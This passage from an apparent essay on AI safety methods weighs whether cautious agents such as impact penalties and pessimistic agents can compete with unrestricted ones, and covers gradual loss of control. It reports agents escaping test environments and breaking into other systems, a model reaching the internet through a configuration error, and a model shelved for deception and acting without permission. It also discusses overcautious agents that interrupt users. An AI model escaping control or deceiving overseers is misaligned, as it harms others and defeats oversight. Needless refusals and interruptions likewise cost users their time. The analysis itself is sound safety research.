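
Li and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, the learned policy's rate of harm approaches that of the best policy for the chosen penalty. The proof requires a simple, linear model of long-term value and records that cover a wide enough range of treatments and patients. It also assumes that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the result. None of these conditions holds by default for a large neural network acting in an open environment, and records of past decisions can't cover a disaster that has never happened.

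The harm figures are estimates too, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have responded to a different treatment. The researchers used the same kind of estimate to set the penalty and to measure its success, so an error in the estimate could affect both. They tried three assumptions about how a patient's responses to different treatments are related, and with the largest penalty the estimated harm rate was between 6.5% and 7.7% under all three. It is reassuring that the result varied little with this assumption, but the method still allows some harm in exchange for better outcomes.

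### The difficulty of testing deployed systems

Li and Shi describe testing on a deployed agent as the most important next step. They intend their work for an agent that makes phone calls for people, and they expect the same principles to apply there, though not the same numbers. Such tests are difficult because nobody can take back a real call or repeat it thousands of times under identical conditions.

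A deployed system may have been safe so far only because it is not yet capable of causing a catastrophe. If so, its safety record is little evidence of whether trained caution would hold in a more capable system.

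## Whether cautious agents can compete with unrestricted ones

A safety method protects people only if somebody uses it. Even if trained caution held up in deployed systems, developers and their customers would have to accept weaker performance. How good a cautious agent has to be to get adopted depends on the work people want from it and on the agents everyone else is using.

### Three standards of performance

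A useful agent only has to be better than nothing. A higher standard is matching a trusted human, and the highest is matching the best unrestricted system. The table shows what the theorems for each family of methods guarantee.

| Family | Better than nothing | As good as a trusted human | As good as the best unrestricted system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalties | Yes, if the measure rates every catastrophe far enough above ordinary work | No promise | No promise |
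| Pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents | Yes, if the mentor is | Yes, eventually | No promise |
| Quantilizers | On the stated goal, if the source is | On the stated goal only | No promise |

A cautious agent can at best match an ideal unrestricted agent on the stated goal, because it rules out some plans that the unrestricted agent can consider. But customers want the task done, regardless of how the agent scores on that goal, so they may prefer a cautious agent while stated goals are as badly flawed as those in Carey's tests of quantilizers. Developers tend to fix the flaws that show up every day, though, and an agent that avoids rare disasters looks no better to customers than one that has not yet caused a disaster.

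In some fields, the best unrestricted systems already outperform trusted humans. In September 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics. An agent that only matched its human mentors could not have done this. A very pessimistic agent would probably have held back even if it had found the proof. A fairly short and fast program can check a proof, so if β is high enough to exclude a catastrophe that takes longer to describe than that program, the agent is also unlikely to write down the proof before its mentor does.

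Whether that loss matters depends on how people use AI and what competition cautious agents face. If people mostly want AI to take over work they already do, matching a good human is enough, because an agent that keeps accounts as well as an accountant for a hundredth of the price will find buyers. If governments keep unrestricted agents off the market, a cautious agent only has to be better than nothing. But if rivals can run unrestricted agents that outcompete or overpower everyone else's, a cautious agent has to match them.

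### Losing control by degrees

Paul Christiano doubted that low impact was the right aim. In the 2018 discussion of Turner's requirements, he said he wanted AI for work such as designing and enforcing agreements on dangerous technology, negotiating, building better-aligned AI and improving institutions. All of this work is meant to change the course of events. An AI adviser that helps two governments agree on a treaty has an enormous effect, and so does one that helps start a war between them. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more objective impact than the intended ones.

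Christiano thought the world was more likely to go wrong over months or years than in a sudden disaster. He described a failure with no single catastrophic act, in which increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and grow more complicated until people can get nothing done without AI and no longer understand enough to choose where they are going. They don't stop to reassess because they don't believe everyone else will give them time. This could still end in a sudden disaster, but not because an AI had a large effect when its designers wanted a small one.

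He conceded that low impact would be the right tool if people could transform the world quickly, had decided not to, and mainly feared doing so by accident. He thought such a decision was unprecedented and quite unlikely, though someone very pessimistic about other ways of aligning AI might still see it as the best hope.

The objection is hard to answer because an impact measure scores one agent's actions, while drift comes from many actions by different agents. Suppose each new use of AI leaves people in control of 99.9% of what they controlled before. A measure loose enough to permit ordinary work would probably permit each of these uses. Yet after 1,000 of them, people would control about 37% of what they did at the start, and after 5,000, less than 1%.

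Turner replied that low-impact agents would slow this process, because each could push the world only a small, bounded amount in a given direction. Under his measure, no single agent would surprise people by suddenly becoming far more capable. A good measure would also keep the combined effect of several agents within the sum of their separate limits.

That would help, but a thousand agents, each with a limit of 0.1%, could still use up everything between them. Someone would have to cap the total, by limiting the number of agents or dividing one budget among them, which no formula inside a single agent can do. In AUP's baseline, the other agents carry on as before, so no agent's penalty includes the drift the others cause.

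Turner's other hope was for technical oracles, systems that answer questions and otherwise leave the world alone. He thought that solving low impact, along with part of the theoretical work on how agents reason, might be enough to build them. People could then ask them how to align more powerful AI. He acknowledged that using the oracles would not, on a simple reading, be low-impact, and said he planned to explain how people might get around this.

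This answers Christiano better than promising a slower drift does, because it leaves the large changes to people who have had good advice. But it has the same elder-care problem. If the measure counts the effects of advice, it will suppress the most valuable answers, and if it ignores them, it will let dangerous answers through. Also, an oracle that only matched its human mentors would save researchers time, but it might not solve a problem they have failed to solve.

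Events in 2026 give some support to both men. Curi and colleagues describe AI that is beginning to speed up its own development, and they quote US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States can't pause because China won't. That is close to Christiano's reason for expecting nobody to stop. However, OpenAI paused part of its work that summer because its agents had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A penalty on gaining power aims to prevent discrete acts of that kind.

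### Whether one reckless developer is enough

Turner listed competition among the reasons for pessimism about impact measures, because it tempts people to cut corners on any safety measure that adds overhead. An impact penalty adds computation and takes time to implement, and training takes longer if developers start with a strict setting and relax it slowly. Turner thought impact measures would probably help most in a world where people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. In that world, the first developer to relax the setting too far, or to discard the penalty, causes a catastrophe for everyone.

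Suppose 20 developers can build such an agent and each has a 5% chance per year of making this mistake. The chance that at least one of them makes it in a given year is 64%. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the overall chance falls only to 62%. If a binding rule cuts every developer's chance to 0.5%, the overall chance falls to about 10%.

One developer's restraint reduces the risk more when few others could cause a disaster. With three developers, the yearly chance of disaster is 14%, and making one of them perfectly careful reduces it to 10%. But if caution slows that developer so much that a careless rival takes its place at the frontier, the chance goes back up to 14%.

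A safe but weaker agent would also be worth having if AI disasters are like industrial accidents, where no single failure ruins everything. A developer with 30% of the market would then prevent roughly 30% of the harm by making its own agents safe, whatever the others do. This is a reasonable way to think about harms like deleted databases, but it doesn't fit outcomes that must not happen even once.

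A cautious agent might instead do decisive work that makes unrestricted agents less dangerous. Some researchers hope that an AI built for one limited task could give people more time to solve alignment properly. Sceptics expect that this would take very advanced coordination, and that a low-impact general agent would lose out to narrower, specialised services that have no impact penalty. An agent that never gains power probably couldn't stop more dangerous AIs itself, so its work would have to be something people can act on, such as a better alignment method.

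Rules that bind everyone would make a loss of performance easier to accept, because rivals would face it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*. Altman, who runs OpenAI, welcomed federal safety requirements but wrote that the company did not need to wait for them. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, and that agreement might be difficult.

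In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it. Even a finished rule might let developers choose their own safeguards, so it would allow impact penalties and pessimistic agents without requiring them.

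### Uses that avoid the competition

Developers could apply an impact measure only during training and testing, when they know least about what a system is trying to do, so it wouldn't have to restrain the product that customers buy. In one version, developers would search only among models built around an explicit planning program whose goal they can read, and would add an impact penalty to that goal. A half-trained model with bad aims would then have a reason not to do anything drastic.

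The finished product would carry no penalty, so the only drawbacks for the developer would be the training time and any ability lost by restricting the search. The loss of ability could be large. Nobody has shown how to build a capable model whose goal people can read off in this way, and a model that behaves well under a penalty may behave differently once the penalty is removed.

A penalty could also keep an AI cautious while it learns human values. The AI might start with laundry and dishes, and take on something like running a company only after it had gathered a lot of evidence about what people want. Its designers would phase out the penalty as the evidence grew. The system as a whole would not be value-agnostic, but it would have a value-agnostic safeguard while its learned values were least reliable.

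The distinction between changes in the world and changes in what people can achieve could help researchers think about other safety problems, even if nobody deploys a penalty.

### What one developer gave up in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work for safety reasons in 2026. In August, it said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some work on models later that month, days after its main rival, Anthropic, argued that Anthropic's safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

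On 28 September, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too prone to deception and to going beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Persistence is much of what people pay for in an agent, so OpenAI faced the same choice as a designer setting a conservatism parameter.

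Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on the same day. Anthropic said the price was unchanged, output was at least 30% faster, and the cost per task was up to 30% lower, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI was therefore holding back while a rival improved its product. It had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet.

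OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said in September that the shift towards safety would have a downside but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement from 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged that stronger evidence requirements slow releases but said they give the company more confidence to proceed, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

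But the delays so far have lasted only weeks. The pause in training lasted 11 days, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, about a month after the planned date for the shelved model. A developer that accepts a delay still expects to sell a full-strength product afterward, whereas a large λ or a β very close to 1 would make the agent less useful on every task for as long as it ran. A company willing to release a product late may not accept that.

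OpenAI also had reasons for restraint that have little to do with catastrophe. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product. Several people responsible for safety had left the company, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without the August pause. In November, California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. These pressures encourage caution that customers, employees and courts can recognise. They give a developer much less reason to adopt methods whose main appeal is protection against disasters nobody has thought to describe.

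OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed tests for recognisable faults, namely deception and acting without permission. This is good evidence that a leading developer will hold back a model that fails such tests, but weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that passed them and scored badly on a value-free measure of impact.

Altman wrote that OpenAI now prepares explicit safety cases, which are structured arguments that a step is safe, before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. A method with a proven bound would strengthen such an argument if the bound applied to trained networks.

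Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision to scrap the model but argued that a private company should not be making it. A company can later reverse a voluntary decision. Freedman expected the length and strength of voluntary efforts to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

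### What customers will put up with

Astra's customers did not leave over the August delay. About a week after the release, so many people were using the model that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. This is some evidence that people will wait for a strong product, but hardly any evidence about whether they would choose a weaker one or one that keeps interrupting them.

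Interruptions take up the user's time on every task. Suppose a task would take a person an hour, and each request for approval takes two minutes to read and answer. After 30 requests, the agent saves no time. Suppose also that, without these approvals, one task in 10,000 would end in a $50,000 loss, such as a deleted database. Approvals that prevented this would be worth $5 per task. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, $5 covers five minutes, enough to answer two or three requests. A Golden Handcuffs agent would make far more requests than that, even after a million steps. Users might also start approving requests without reading them, and the requests would then no longer prevent losses.

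Caution reduces an agent's usefulness much less when it affects few users. Anthropic added safeguards to Sonnet 5.5 that restrict high-risk requests for cyberattacks and pass some of these tasks to other models. People who use it for office work will rarely encounter them. Anthropic could target these safeguards narrowly because it could describe the danger. But an agent that is cautious about everything new will interrupt any user who asks for something new.

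The calculation for the deleted database also assumes that the loss falls on the user. A catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the agent, so its users have little reason to pay to prevent one. They notice its unnecessary questions but not the disasters it prevents. Excessive pessimism may be a graceful failure, as Cohen argues, but customers who notice it may switch to a less cautious rival unless the law makes that rival's developer or users pay for the risk they impose on others.
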